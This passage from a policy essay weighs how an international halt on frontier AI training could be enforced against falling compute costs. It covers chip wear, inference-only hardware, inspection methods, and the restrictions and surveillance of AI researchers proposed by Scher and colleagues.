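### What could slow the expansion

The most direct reply to Hanson is that a ban on large training runs would also slow gains in efficiency, because some improvements help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the computing power needed for large runs by a factor of 10 to 50. It also reports that some other improvements of this kind showed little benefit, or did harm, at small scale. Developers say that many ideas look promising in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so without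 large runs nobody could tell which ideas work.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations that went into two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. One of Hanson's readers, a machine-learning engineer, added that the field has more ideas than compute to test them, so researchers could spend a pause working through the backlog. A ban on large runs would probably slow progress without stopping it. If it cut the yearly gain from tenfold to threefold, the run would fit on 16 chips in eight years instead of four.

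Another reply is that chips wear out. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so hidden stocks would shrink if governments controlled the supply of new chips, but too slowly to help much by itself. If a quarter of an evader's chips failed every year, about a third would still work after four years. If the number of chips needed fell tenfold a year, it would fall ten-thousandfold over the same period. Owners also retire many chips because faster ones have come out, and an evader who couldn't get new chips would keep using the old ones.

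Chip wear matters more when combined with the "hardwired pause" and its inference-only chips. Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that these chips would restrain AI systems as well as people, since a model could not use them to train its successor. Better algorithms would then help only those who still had old chips or could build new ones. But an ordinary gaming computer can also train small models, and if requirements kept falling, the plan would eventually have to cover consumer hardware. Even on the slowest estimate, a threefold improvement each year, ten years of progress would cut the chips needed for the training run from 145,000 to two or three. The plan's ten-year term is therefore close to the longest that a hardware limit could last without other measures.

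Better inspection tools would make monitoring each site less intrusive. MIRI's researchers have worked on a method that detects training from a chip's power and memory use without reading the data on it, and on another that lets inspectors check what enters and leaves a data centre while the contents stay encrypted. These tools would not reduce the number of sites to monitor, and they are of no use at a site that inspectors have not found.

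The best reply may be that a temporary pause need not last long enough for any of this to matter. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing a paper on catching illicit chips, asks whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs become too small to police. If so, a pause could be enforceable for some years but not for ever. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes quick restrictions on existing data centres that would make training with current algorithms impractical. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around them, unless AI systems sped up the research. Governments could use that year to develop sturdier controls.

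A limit on hardware alone works well for a pause of six months or two years, and on most estimates for one of three or four years. It does not help those who want a halt to last as long as the danger does. Scher and colleagues would lift their halt only after researchers had built up a record, over years, of solving the problem of making AI safe, which they say could take decades. Hanson's complaint about the word "pause" is fair against such a proposal, and Scher and colleagues know that a hardware limit could not hold that long by itself.

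### Limiting research as well

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes training cheaper. Their draft covers four kinds: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which would be forbidden. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because AI could still improve through better algorithms under a cap on compute. *The Closing Window* agrees that any halt of more than a few months would probably need some restriction of this sort.

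Hanson's argument depends on costs continuing to fall, so the restriction on research would answer it if it stopped that fall. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the guess speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would turn a tenfold yearly gain into one of about 26%, and the training run would take 40 years rather than four to fit on 16 chips. Progress would probably fall by less than that, since the remaining researchers could choose the most promising ideas. According to Epoch AI, much recent progress may also have come from better training data rather than better algorithms, so the restrictions would have to cover work on data too.

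A long halt requires a limit on knowledge, which is what Joy asked for in 2000. It therefore gives up the main advantage of policing chips, and the objections Joy's critics raised then become relevant again.

Gilder and Vigilante's argument from dispersion applies well to the equipment, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, but it applies less well to the people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Most of them have put their names on papers, so the state could start identifying them from lists of authors. Scher expects rogue academics with small budgets to advance slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach.

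The monitoring could be severe for the people on the list. The draft provides for interviews by the United States and China, tracking of researchers' employment, and auditors stationed inside companies. An American who used to work on training methods might have to answer a Chinese official's questions, with a US official in the room to prevent misconduct. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible measures goes further and includes sting operations, software that monitors employees' devices, review of papers before publication, and polygraph tests, which Scher admits are not known to be reliable. Another measure is to search people's requests to AI systems for signs of forbidden research, which would extend the monitoring well beyond researchers to anyone who uses a monitored AI service.

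Scher does not recommend all of these measures, and says some may prove undesirable. The gentlest is to protect and reward whistleblowers, on whom Joy also relied. The American financial regulator pays people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures also have precedents in free countries. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The government also restricted the export of encryption methods until 1996. Neither policy turned the United States into a police state, though the encryption rules do little to recommend controlling algorithms.

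Monitoring a few tens of thousands of specialists is very different from monitoring everyone, and intelligence agencies already monitor their own staff in many of the same ways. But those staff chose jobs that require it, while AI researchers would be monitored because of what they already know, perhaps for decades. The strong form of the 2000 objection therefore does not apply to the regime that Scher and colleagues propose, but a milder form does, because a government would treat a whole profession as suspects.

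The inseparability premise is a bigger problem for the draft. Scher's scheme classes some organisations as high-risk because their permitted work resembles the forbidden kind. If Belrose was right that safety research is closely tied to other AI research, the ban would also hinder the work that is supposed to end the halt.

Hanson's worry about widening scope also applies to the draft's restrictions on research. They start with machine learning but are meant to extend to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the international body could immediately change the boundaries of forbidden research, along with the limits on training runs and cluster size, for up to thirty days. After that, the change would need the approval of the governing council, whose first two members, the United States and China,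 would each have a veto. The veto limits the official's power, but it protects researchers only if at least one of the two governments wants to protect them.

Scher and colleagues admit that someone could misuse these powers for authoritarian ends, and propose narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their main defence is that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they argue, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and if it obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This is a good reply to critics who expect AI to be controllable, but an odd one for MIRI to rely on, since its researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligence obey anyone. Their stronger defence is that extinction is worse than a monitored profession, though this does not persuade Hanson, who considers extinction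 by AI unlikely any time soon.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of it, and perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections of principle than monitoring scientists, but software is easy to copy and hard to find, and some of the models that can help with research may be small enough to run on a home computer. A ban on research would then have to cover consumer computers, even though Scher and colleagues proposed restricting research so that those computers could be left alone.
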